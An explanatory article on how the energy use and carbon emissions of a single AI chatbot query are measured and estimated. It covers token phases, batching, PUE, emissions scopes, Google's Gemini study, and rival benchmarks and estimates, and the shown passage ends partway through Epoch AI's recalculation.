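# The carbon cost of an AI query, and whether it should count in decisions to use or deploy AI

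## What happens when an AI model answers, and how its emissions are reckoned

The carbon cost of an AI query is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted because an AI system answered a request. Most of it comes from the power stations that supply the data centre, and a smaller part from the factories that made the chips. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Producing such a model takes a long and expensive computation called training. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

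No meter shows the carbon emissions from a single answer, but a company that runs a model can measure the electricity its machines use and divide it by the number of requests they served. Everyone else has to estimate, which requires knowing what the machines do to produce an answer.

### From a typed question to a finished answer

When someone asks a chatbot how a heat pump works, the text goes to a data centre, where software may first pass it through smaller models. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini app, for example, uses supporting models to classify prompts, route them and rank results. One query, meaning the person's request and everything the system does to answer it, can therefore involve several model calls, each a single run of a model.

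Before the main model runs, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, and 75 words at roughly 100 tokens. The input is usually longer than what the person typed, because the system adds standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation.

The model then works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores the results in working memory. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all the tokens before it.

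The two phases load the hardware very differently. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and the chip must fetch them from memory before it can calculate with them. During prefill one fetch serves the whole prompt. During decode the chip fetches the numbers again for every single token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, found that in one large part of the model the calculations per byte fetched fell from about 95 in prefill to about 8 in decode. Operators soften this waste by batching, which means serving many people's requests on the same chips at once so that they share each fetch. Batching can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, as Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Where Do the Joules Go?*

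### Why the length of the answer usually matters most

Wang and colleagues tested the two phases separately on a single Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip. When they fixed the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048, the energy stayed at about 440 joules (a joule is one watt for one second). When they fixed the prompt at 64 tokens and varied the answer, the energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by about 1.72 joules per extra output token. These figures exclude the chip's idle power, so the true totals are somewhat higher. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programming work. Decoding took most of the energy in four of five tasks, and the exception was a task whose input was far longer than its output.

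This is why many estimators count output tokens and little else. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) fix the prompt at 500 tokens in their main analysis, so the result depends largely on the answer's length. The visible answer can be much shorter than the total output, though, because reasoning models write long intermediate working before they reply, and OpenAI counts those hidden tokens as output.

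The rule weakens when the prompt is very long, though two recent studies seem to disagree about how much this matters. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, ran small open models on an optimised server and found that one output token used 750 to 850 times the energy of one input token. They conclude that input energy stays effectively negligible even beyond 100,000 tokens. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, conclude that estimates must include input energy. They measured a larger model with prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. By their fitted equation, a 500-token answer takes about thirteen times as much energy with the longest prompt as with the shortest. The increase comes from a step in the model that compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length.

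Separating energy per token from energy per request resolves much of the disagreement. In Ruf and Detyniecki's test, processing a prompt of about 112,000 tokens, roughly a book, took 1,005 joules. At their ratio, that is the energy of only about 150 output tokens, but it is still more than half the energy of a request if the answer is a single paragraph. Both teams measured the results given here without batching, and batching would probably narrow the gap between input and output. When a person types two sentences and gets four paragraphs back, the answer's length still matters most for energy use.

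Energy per token can also mislead because it can fall as answers get longer. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the energy of a request into a fixed part, for prefill and setup, and a part that grows with each output token. When they lengthened a small model's answers from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, because more tokens shared the fixed part, but the total energy rose fivefold. A provider can therefore advertise better efficiency per token while each answer uses more electricity.

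### Watts, watt-hours and the rest of the data centre

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 40-watt bulb uses 200 Wh in five hours, in an example from the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Household electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 1,000 Wh. A 100-watt bulb uses that much in ten hours, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the 440 joules in Wang and colleagues' test is about 0.12 Wh.

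Ostrovsky estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh to reply to a 100-word message, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh a day.

The accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, use only part of the electricity. For a typical Gemini text prompt, Elsworth and colleagues attribute 58% to the accelerators and 25% to the host computers' processors and memory. Idle machines kept ready take another 10%, and cooling, power conversion and other overhead take 8% (the shares are rounded). Ostrovsky puts the chips' share lower, at less than half of an AI data centre's power. Both figures can be right, since Google's describes one product in data centres with unusually low overhead.

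Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, the data centre uses another 0.2 for cooling and other overhead. Google reports an average of 1.09. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so a data centre full of idle servers can still have a low PUE.

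### From electricity to greenhouse gas

Power stations and factories emit several greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. To add them up, analysts convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect, and call the result carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e.

Carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, links electricity use to emissions and varies widely with how the power is generated. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reproduces figures for two language models of nearly equal size. Training BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours (one megawatt-hour is 1,000 kWh) and training OPT took 324. But BLOOM's electricity had a carbon intensity of 57 grams per kilowatt-hour and OPT's had 231, so training BLOOM emitted about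 25 tonnes of CO2e and training OPT about 70.

Companies report their emissions in three categories, called scopes, set by an accounting standard named the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scope 1 covers fuel that the company burns itself, such as gas in a turbine beside its data centre. Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else up and down the supply chain, including the manufacture of its chips. The scope depends on who is reporting. Electricity that a data-centre operator buys falls in the operator's scope 2, but it falls in scope 3 for a law firm that pays for a chatbot that runs there, so adding the two companies' totals counts it twice.

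### The chain of calculation

The pieces combine into a short formula:

```
emissions per answer = energy per answer × carbon intensity
                       + share of training
                       + share of hardware

total emissions      = emissions per answer × number of answers
```

Versions of this calculation are used throughout the field. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* multiplies energy by carbon intensity, adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and divides by a unit of use such as one request. Elsworth and colleagues do much the same for a Gemini prompt, with scope 1 and scope 3 emissions in place of the hardware term. After crediting Google's clean energy purchases, they find that electricity accounts for about 70% of the prompt's total emissions.

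Whether to count training is contested. Elsworth and colleagues leave it out, while Ostrovsky's figure includes a share of the emissions from developing the model. The Green Software Foundation has since extended its standard to AI, with separate scores for providers and consumers. The provider score covers development and training, and the consumer score covers inference, according to the foundation's announcement, *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*.

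The table works the formula through once. All its inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and none describes a real product.

| Step | Illustrative input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the accelerators | 540 output tokens at 2 joules each | 0.3 Wh |
| Add host computers and idle machines | 0.2 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| Multiply by PUE | 1.2 | 0.6 Wh |
| Multiply by carbon intensity | 400 g per kWh | 0.24 g |
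| Add a share of training | 10,000 tonnes over 100 billion answers | 0.10 g |
| Add a share of hardware | 28 g per machine-hour over about 470 answers | 0.06 g |
| Emissions per answer | | 0.40 g |

The hardware line uses the Green Software Foundation's example of a device that caused 1,000 kg of emissions in manufacture and lasts four years, or about 28 grams for every hour of its life. The most common mistake is forgetting to convert the energy to kilowatt-hours in the carbon-intensity line, where 0.6 Wh should be entered as 0.0006 kWh.

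If each answer causes 0.4 grams of emissions, a person who asks ten questions a day causes about 1.5 kg a year, and a service that gives a billion answers a day causes about 146,000 tonnes a year.

If the data centre's electricity emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour and the other inputs stay the same, emissions from electricity fall to 0.03 grams and the total falls to 0.19 grams. Training and hardware then account for more than 80% of the total, up from 40%. With the original electricity supply, an answer ten times as long needs about ten times the electricity and machine time, which raises its emissions to about 3.1 grams.

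### Four questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about AI and the climate often quote correct figures at each other and still disagree, because the figures answer different questions.

The formula gives average emissions per query. It assigns each answer a share of the emissions that many users cause jointly, including those from a training run that finished months ago and from servers that were idle overnight. This average is reasonable for comparing two products or filling in a sustainability report.

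Multiplying a typical query's emissions by the number of prompts underestimates AI's total emissions. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that this method misses 70 to 93% of the electricity. A small number of very heavy requests use most of the power, and one visible prompt can trigger many hidden model calls. Ostrovsky describes individual messages as a tiny part of a household's energy use and AI's total demand as small but growing fast.

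In the short run, one more query often adds less carbon than the average suggests, because the training is over, the servers are already on, and the request may fit into a batch that the chips were going to process anyway. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, with short prompts and ten-token answers, processing sixteen requests together took only about two and a half times the energy of processing one, so each additional request used about a tenth as much as the first. With prompts of 4,000 tokens, each additional request used over four-fifths as much as the first. Over years the reasoning changes, because companies build data centres and train new models in response to demand, though no single query can be matched to a particular building.

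A person deciding whether to use a chatbot, or a hospital deciding whether to buy one, needs to know not only its emissions but also what the answer is worth and what they would have done without it. Rottenberg and colleagues give the example of digital entertainment, whose social or economic benefits may outweigh its environmental harm. Using AI can also raise or lower emissions elsewhere. Koomey (2026), in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, separates the energy that AI systems consume from the effects of applying them and from their wider effects on the economy. AI could make it cheaper to extract fossil fuels, or it could help batteries bring more renewable power onto the grid. Koomey and his co-author Eric Masanet hold that nobody can know in advance whether the long-run net effect will be an increase or a decrease.

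## Choose what to count: the unit, the boundary and the average

Google has published two figures, 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh, for the energy that a typical Gemini text prompt used in May 2025. Google measured both itself, but it counted different things in each. Anyone who uses the formula above also has to decide, before measuring anything, what counts as one "answer", which equipment to include, and which kind of average should represent millions of unequal requests.

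### Query, million tokens or completed task

A per-query figure is easy to grasp but doesn't show how much work the query involved. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* cites a study of large models by Oviedo and colleagues, in which a query with 300 output tokens used a median of 0.31 Wh and one with 5,000 output tokens used 3.91 Wh. Energy use varies even more for agents, which make many model calls and use tools to carry out one request.

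In *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026) put the number of model calls behind a single agent request at 5 to more than 50. They propose measuring emissions in kilograms of CO2e per million tokens rather than per request, and reporting electricity alongside. Providers usually bill by the token, so many business customers already have the counts. Watershed, which employs most of the paper's authors, published the framework in August 2026. It sells carbon accounting, so it gains if more companies decide they need such estimates.

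Electricity use per token doesn't account for the length of a model's answers. Suppose one model uses 1 Wh per thousand tokens and answers in 300 tokens, while another uses 0.5 Wh per thousand and answers in 1,200. The second looks twice as efficient per token but uses twice the electricity per answer. Bistline and colleagues concede that their unit may make long, low-value output look better than it should. Models also cut text into tokens differently, so a million tokens represents a slightly different amount of text from one provider to another.

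Input and output tokens also need separate counts. The framework assumes that an output token takes three times the energy of an input token, but Ruf and Detyniecki found that it took 750 to 850 times as much on a server without batching. For a customer who sends three input tokens for every output token received, input accounts for half the electricity at the assumed ratio and less than 1% at the measured one.

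Mytton argues for measuring energy per completed task, which would include retries, tool calls and long hidden reasoning. This unit comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, since a model that succeeds at the first attempt can use less electricity than one that uses less per attempt but needs three. But someone must decide when a task is complete. Bistline and colleagues considered the unit and set it aside for now because no auditable measure of output quality exists.

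A company choosing between two models for the same job can avoid that problem by running both on a sample of its own work and counting the successes. For an annual emissions inventory, tokens are more practical. Companies without token counts often estimate emissions from spending instead, which can be far off. In a worked example by Bistline and colleagues, a calculation from spending puts $100,000 of AI use at 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, while a detailed calculation from tokens puts it at 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes.

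### Where to draw the boundary

The system boundary is the list of activities whose energy or emissions an estimate includes. The table compares the boundary that Elsworth and colleagues used for Gemini with the one in the Watershed framework.

| Item | Gemini study | Watershed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | Counted: 0.14 Wh | Counted |
| Host computer (processor and memory) | Counted: 0.06 Wh | Counted |
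| Idle machines held in reserve | Counted: 0.02 Wh | Counted |
| Cooling and power conversion | Counted: 0.02 Wh | Counted, through PUE |
| Routing and classifier models | Counted | Counted, but rules unsettled |
| Network | Left out | Only the server's own network card |
| User's device | Left out | Left out |
| Training | Left out | Counted on a separate line |
| Making the hardware | Counted in emissions only | Counted |

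The idle machines do no work for any particular user, but they belong in the figure because the service needs them to answer promptly during sudden peaks and breakdowns. Benchmarks that run one busy machine in a laboratory leave them out.

Google left out the external network and users' devices because it does not control them, and it estimated that the network inside its data centres was negligible for a text prompt. Leaving out devices probably matters little for a chatbot. AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) puts users' equipment at about 3% of the footprint of inference. Bistline and colleagues assign the device's emissions to the user's own account, which avoids counting them twice.

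It is harder to decide whether to count safety classifiers, small models that check a request or an answer for harmful content and may run before and after the main model. Bistline and colleagues distinguish the energy boundary, which is the equipment counted for each unit of computing, from the workload boundary, which is the computing steps counted as part of the service. An estimate can include every fan and spare server and still be too low if it covers only the call to the main model. Elsworth and colleagues counted Gemini's supporting models, though they do not mention safety checks by name.

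### How Google metered its own fleet

Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every model that serves the Gemini app and matching each one to the machines that run it. They read the power drawn at those machines' power supplies, and tracked how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it sat idle. The rest is arithmetic:

```
total energy      = sum over machines and hours of
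                    (power × time assigned × PUE)
overhead          = sum of (power × time assigned × (PUE − 1))
idle energy       = sum of (idle power × idle time)
active energy     = total energy − overhead − idle energy

energy per prompt = total energy / number of prompts
```

They split the active energy between accelerators and host computers according to the power each drew. Each measurement covered at least a day, so prompts that fell only partly within it made no noticeable difference.

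This method's strength is that it reflects how heavily the machines were actually loaded. Outsiders have to guess the load or recreate it in a test, and their results vary widely. Elsworth and colleagues cite two tests of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (about 1.7 Wh per prompt), and the other implied about 3,600 (about 0.28 Wh per prompt).

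The team also calculated the narrow figure of 0.10 Wh to compare Gemini with such tests. In their announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) say it counts only the active chips' energy and call it "an optimistic scenario at best". According to the technical paper, the figure also covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a benchmark on a fully loaded machine.

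The two differences contribute about equally. In those efficient data centres, the host computers add 0.04 Wh to the chips' 0.10 Wh, idle machines add 0.02 Wh and overhead adds 0.01 Wh, for a full-boundary total of 0.17 Wh. Moving from the best sites to the whole fleet adds the remaining 0.07 Wh.

Someone who has measured only the chips' energy use can estimate the total by multiplying by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its fleet-wide chip figure in Elsworth and colleagues' results. Journalists at MIT Technology Review had earlier doubled the chip energy to allow for everything else. The lower multiplier suits an operator as efficient as Google, provided the chips in the test were about as busy as chips in real service.

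Reusing someone else's figure can also lead to counting the same energy twice. Bistline and colleagues derive their default values from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming a prompt of about 500 tokens. Their defaults, 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, give exactly 0.24 Wh for 375 tokens in and 125 out. Their framework then multiplies by PUE to add data-center overhead, which the 0.24 Wh already includes, so it appears to count Google's overhead twice. The error is only about 9% because Google's overhead is low.

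### A median of models

The mean is the total energy divided by the number of prompts. The median is the middle value when the prompts are sorted by energy use. If five prompts use 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.2 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 2 Wh. The median describes an ordinary prompt better, but only the mean gives the total when multiplied by the number of prompts.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, either very long or served by little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and these outliers change a good deal over time. They calculated each model's average energy per prompt, then ordered the prompts by the average of the model that served them rather than by each prompt's own energy use. The published "median" is the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

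An invented example shows how such a figure behaves:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 0.1 Wh |
| Medium | 35% | 0.3 Wh |
| Large | 20% | 2.0 Wh |

The middle prompt goes to the medium model, so the published figure is 0.3 Wh, while the mean across all prompts is 0.55 Wh. If the large model's energy doubles, the mean rises to 0.95 Wh but the published figure doesn't change. If the operator instead moves a tenth of all prompts from the medium model to the small one, the published figure falls by two-thirds, to 0.1 Wh, although the mean barely changes. A few enormous prompts sent to the medium model would also raise that model's average, and therefore the published figure, even though the method was meant to exclude such outliers.

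### The 33-fold fall

By this measure, the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. (Bistline and colleagues give the fall in energy as 47-fold, but that number belongs to the emissions from electricity, which also fell because Google's supply became cleaner on paper.)

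The size of the fall implies that Google's median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. In 2023, Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the electricity demand of data centres, estimated that a ChatGPT prompt used around 3 Wh. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) describes claims of that size as often resting on speculation and outdated assumptions. The two products differ, but Google's figure suggests that 3 Wh was not an absurd estimate for its time.

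It is harder to say how much of the fall came from doing the same work with less electricity. Google credits better chips and software, and smaller models that it trained to imitate its larger ones. If the middle prompt moved from a large model to a small one, the published figure would have dropped sharply, as in the invented example. Google does not publish each model's share of the prompts, so outsiders can't separate this effect from the rest. Users may have lost nothing from any such shift, since Vahdat and Dean report that answer quality rose over the same year.

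Google's electricity demand still grew by 37% in 2025, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* by Brandt (2026), the company's chief sustainability officer. That figure covers the whole company, of which the Gemini app is one part. The fall described above is also a poor basis for a forecast. Vahdat and Dean warn in a footnote to their announcement that the findings do not indicate future performance.

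### What outside researchers objected to

Researchers both welcomed and criticised the study. Jae-Won Chung, who helps lead the ML.Energy benchmark at the University of Michigan, called it "the most comprehensive analysis so far" in an interview (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*). The criticism was mostly about what Google had left out.

The prompt length is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to use the number. Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use and air pollution at the University of California, Riverside, complained to Calma, in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, that Google gave no word or token counts for its median prompt. Google's paper doesn't explain why. Without a length, nobody can convert 0.24 Wh into energy per token, so Bistline and colleagues had to assume 500 tokens. If the true length were 1,000,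 their default values would be double what they should be.

Ren and de Vries-Gao also objected that Google had compared its median with earlier estimates that were averages. Google preferred the median because outliers distort the mean. That is a good reason to use it for describing a typical prompt, but it doesn't explain why the company could not publish both. In a separate post, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton calls the median pragmatic and asks for percentiles and per-token figures as well. Crownhart identifies the missing total of daily queries as another major gap. With the mean and the number of queries, readers could calculate how much electricity the whole product uses. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, welcomed the release but told Crownhart that it could not replace standardised comparisons.

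The study covers only text prompts, so it excludes images and video, which can take much more energy. It also excludes training, which it leaves to future work. These exclusions make 0.24 Wh a poor figure for "using AI", though they don't make it wrong for answering a text prompt. Some text prompts use more than the median, as Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-author, acknowledged to Crownhart. He gave the example of feeding in dozens of books and asking for a detailed synopsis. Critics disputed how Google calculated emissions and water use, but this does not affect the energy result.

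### Disclosures by other companies, and since

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 0.24 Wh, though people often set the two side by side. AI Singapore points out that Altman gave an average, whereas Google reported a median, and Elsworth and colleagues note that Altman explained neither his boundary nor his method. The French company Mistral published a life-cycle study in July 2025 that put a 400-token answer at 1.14 grams of CO2e. The study specifies the answer's length, which Google omits, but its headline result is in emissions, so readers must estimate the electricity used before comparing it with the other two.

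The largest developers have published little since. On its environmental impact page, updated in June 2026, OpenAI still describes energy benchmarks for its own models as unpublished and relies on an outside estimate of 0.3 Wh from Epoch AI. In August 2026, Bistline and colleagues described Google as the only developer of leading models to publish per-prompt figures in such detail, which excludes both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the 33-fold fall, according to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* (theheartoft). The press was still discussing the May 2025 results in November 2026, when *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) examined the study's water figure.

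In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a consultancy, launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models that nobody outside the company can measure. It tests open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and infers the closed model's energy per token from them. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* states its boundary clearly and includes host computers, idle capacity and cooling. It also gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so the comparison leaves out the extra energy that some models use by writing longer answers.

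### A checklist for any published figure

1. Find the unit and its size. A figure per query needs a token count, including hidden reasoning, before anyone can compare it with another model's.
2. List the equipment it covers. If it covers only the chips, multiply by 1.7 to 2 for the rest of the data centre.
3. Check whether it already includes PUE before multiplying by PUE.
4. Look for the other model calls behind the request, such as routing, safety checks and an agent's intermediate steps.
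5. Establish whether it is a mean or a median, and of what. Don't multiply a median by the number of queries to get a total.
6. See whether it comes from a live service, a laboratory test or a calculation. A test that handles one request at a time will usually come out too high for a busy service.
7. Note the month and the model. At the pace Google reports, a figure can be wrong by a factor of ten within a year.
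8. Note which uses it excludes, especially images, video, long documents and agents.
9. Find out who published it and whether anyone else has checked it. Google's announcement states that no independent third party had verified its data.

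## Estimate the electricity behind one answer

Google metered its own machines. Estimators who can't do that have three options. They can test an open model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. They can calculate the electricity use from the power and speed of the hardware. Or they can infer the electricity use of a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, from similar open models.

| Method | What it requires | What it suits | Main weakness |
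|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Power readings and a count of tokens or requests | Reporting on a service one runs | Covers that service only |
| Benchmarking open models | A test server and a downloadable model | Comparing models or settings | The result depends on how busy the test server is |
| Modelling from hardware | Power, speed and answer length | Rough figures, and finding out what drives them | A wrong guess about load can change the result several-fold |
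| Inferring closed models | Tests of open models, and the closed model's speed | Comparing commercial products | Outsiders can't check the result |

### Metering one's own machines

Dividing a machine's power in watts by the tokens it writes per second gives the energy per token in joules. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) applies this to figures Apple published for its desktop computers. An M5 Ultra machine drew about 300 watts at its peak, and it wrote 19.69 tokens per second with an open model of 27 billion parameters. That comes to about 15 joules per token, or roughly 2 Wh for a 500-token answer.

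The true figure is lower, because average power is below the peak. Storing the parameters at lower precision would also cut the energy by a factor of three or four. But the desktop would still be much less efficient per token than a busy data-centre chip, because it has no other users' requests to batch.

On a server, software can read the power sensors built into the accelerators. Those readings leave out the host computer and the cooling, so they need the multiplier of 1.7 to 2 described above. Whoever does the metering must also choose which tokens to divide the energy by. Boettiger's carbon dashboard divides by input and output tokens together, and he warns that dividing by output tokens alone would make the figure per token look 10 to 20 times as high. Either choice gives the right total if the per-token figure is later multiplied by a count of the same kind of tokens.

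Without direct measurements, people often estimate electricity use by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum power. Michigan Engineering (2026) describes many estimates of AI's growth as "envelope" calculations of this kind, which give only the highest possible energy use.

### Two benchmarks of one open model

Energy measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, show how much the design of a test matters. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, from the University of Michigan, runs models on an optimised server that handles many requests at once, as a commercial service would. AI Energy Score, from Hugging Face and Salesforce, handles requests one at a time, without the specialised software that commercial services use.

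Oviedo and colleagues list ML.ENERGY's result as a median of 0.04 Wh per query and AI Energy Score's as an average of 1.72 Wh, which is 43 times as much. Both tests used the model at 16-bit precision. Oviedo and colleagues convert the higher figure to 8-bit precision, which is common in commercial use, and get 1.01 Wh. They leave the lower figure unchanged because its test used half as many chips as their standard server. After the conversion, the higher figure is 25 times the lower.

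Batching probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Chung and colleagues found that it cut energy per token by only a factor of three to five. The two teams also used different serving software, and one reported a median while the other reported a mean. Caravaca and colleagues tested the same model and measured 0.08 Wh for 300 output tokens, which falls between the two results.

AI Energy Score is meant for comparing models, not for estimating the electricity use of a popular chatbot. It rates models from one to five stars, and at launch it covered 166 models across ten tasks, according to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*. The comparison is fair because every model is tested under identical conditions, and the results are realistic for somebody who will run a model for one user at a time. Multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT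 users would greatly overstate the total. ML.ENERGY's results are better for estimating a chatbot's electricity use, once the electricity used by the rest of the data centre is added.

Benchmark results also go out of date. In May 2025 MIT Technology Review used open Llama models as stand-ins for closed ones whose developers would not share useful figures. It estimated that a response from the 405-billion-parameter version used 6,706 joules, as Willison reports, or about 1.9 Wh. Half of that was an allowance for equipment other than the chips, which leaves about 0.93 Wh for the chips. Version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY, from the same year, has a median of 0.21 Wh for the chips, less than a quarter as much.

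*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) advises against comparing open models by how many tokens they write instead of testing their energy use. Across the tested configurations, the number of tokens varied by a factor of 6 to 14, and the energy per token varied by a factor of 3 to 10. Ranking by tokens alone can therefore pick out a substantially different set of models as efficient than ranking by measured energy.

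### Calculating from power and speed

Oviedo and colleagues estimate the energy of a query from the power and speed of a node, a server that usually holds eight accelerators. In its basic form, their formula is:

```
energy (Wh) = PUE × node power (kW) × output tokens
              / (tokens per second × 3.6)
```

Dividing the answer's tokens by the node's speed gives the answer's share of the node's time. Multiplying that time by the node's power gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours. The speed must be the node's total output for all its users. A chatbot user sees only the speed of one answer, which is far lower.

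A node with eight H100 chips, Nvidia's standard data-centre accelerator of 2023 and 2024, draws at most 10.2 kW. Oviedo and colleagues assume that it averages about 70% of that, or 7.14 kW. If the node generates 2,300 tokens per second, an illustrative speed for a large model, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of its time and uses 0.93 kilojoules. A PUE of 1.2 raises that to 1.12 kilojoules, or about 0.31 Wh.

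With fewer requests to batch, the node generates fewer tokens per second. It also draws somewhat less power, so the energy per answer rises more slowly than the speed falls. The last column below assumes that power falls in a straight line towards 2.7 kW, Oviedo and colleagues' figure for an idle node.

| Tokens per second | Energy if power stays at 7.14 kW | Energy if power falls with speed |
|---|---|---|
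| 2,300 | 0.31 Wh | 0.31 Wh |
| 1,150 | 0.62 Wh | 0.43 Wh |
| 230 | 3.1 Wh | 1.4 Wh |

An early measurement shows the same effect. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues measured about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a research server. According to Epoch AI, that server handled only 558 requests an hour and did not batch them, which works out to an average power draw of about 2.2 kW. A busy commercial service would have spread similar power over far more answers.

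Speed is also the hardest input to get right. In the Nvidia benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues use, the 405-billion-parameter Llama generates 4,572 tokens per second for short prompts with long answers, but only 449 for long prompts with short answers, because the node produces no output tokens while it processes a prompt. Even with identical prompt and answer lengths, two published tests of this model on eight H100s gave 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second. An estimator should therefore look for a speed measured with similar prompts and answers.

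### The median of 0.31 Wh

To allow for this variation, Oviedo and colleagues ran the formula 10,000 times for each model, with randomly drawn answer lengths, power levels and PUE values. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Much of that range comes from differences in answer length (the middle half of the simulated answers ran from 129 to 618 tokens), so it isn't a margin of error for an answer of known length.

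Independent measurements support the result. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the simulation gives a median of 0.39 Wh. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for the chips alone, and multiplying that by Google's ratio of 1.72 gives 0.36 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues assume a fully loaded node in their 0.31 Wh estimate. For a whole service, they multiply by 1.31 to allow for quieter hours, spare machines and networking. This raises the median to about 0.41 Wh, which is fairer to compare with Google's 0.24 Wh because Google counted idle machines. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 GWh in total. That is a mean of 0.73 Wh per query, well above the median because long answers use more electricity.

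They also conclude that estimates based on non-production conditions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. The low end corresponds to DeepSeek-R1, for which the International Energy Agency's figure is about 2.25 Wh and theirs is 0.63 Wh. The high end corresponds to a smaller model, Mixtral 8x22B, for which the agency's figure is about 1.25 Wh and theirs is 0.06 Wh. These comparisons make a strong case against using an unbatched test to describe a busy service, but don't provide a correction factor for other estimates, because the size of the error depends on the model and the test.

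### Where the 3 Wh figure came from

For two years, the best-known number in this debate was about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, ten times as much as a Google search. Alex de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) published it in the journal *Joule* in 2023. According to Epoch AI, he started from a February 2023 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of what it cost to run ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis assumed a model with 175 billion parameters on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, and queries with 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. De Vries converted the computing into electricity at the server's maximum of 800 watts per chip, which gave 2.9 Wh.

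The claim that an AI query uses "ten times a Google search" compared a 2023 estimate with a figure of 0.3 Wh per search that Google published in 2009. By 2023 a search may have used less electricity, because hardware had improved, or more, because searches had become more complex.

In February 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the figure for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model:

1. Assume an answer of 500 tokens. A large collection of chatbot conversations had averaged about half that, so this errs on the high side.
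2. Assume that each token uses 100 billion of the model's parameters and that each parameter needs two arithmetic operations. The answer then takes 100 trillion operations.
3. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed it would need about 0.1 seconds.
4. Assume that the chip achieves only 10% of its full speed, to allow for time spent waiting for data. The answer then takes about one second.
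5. Allow 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the server and the data centre, and assume that average power is 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 Wh.

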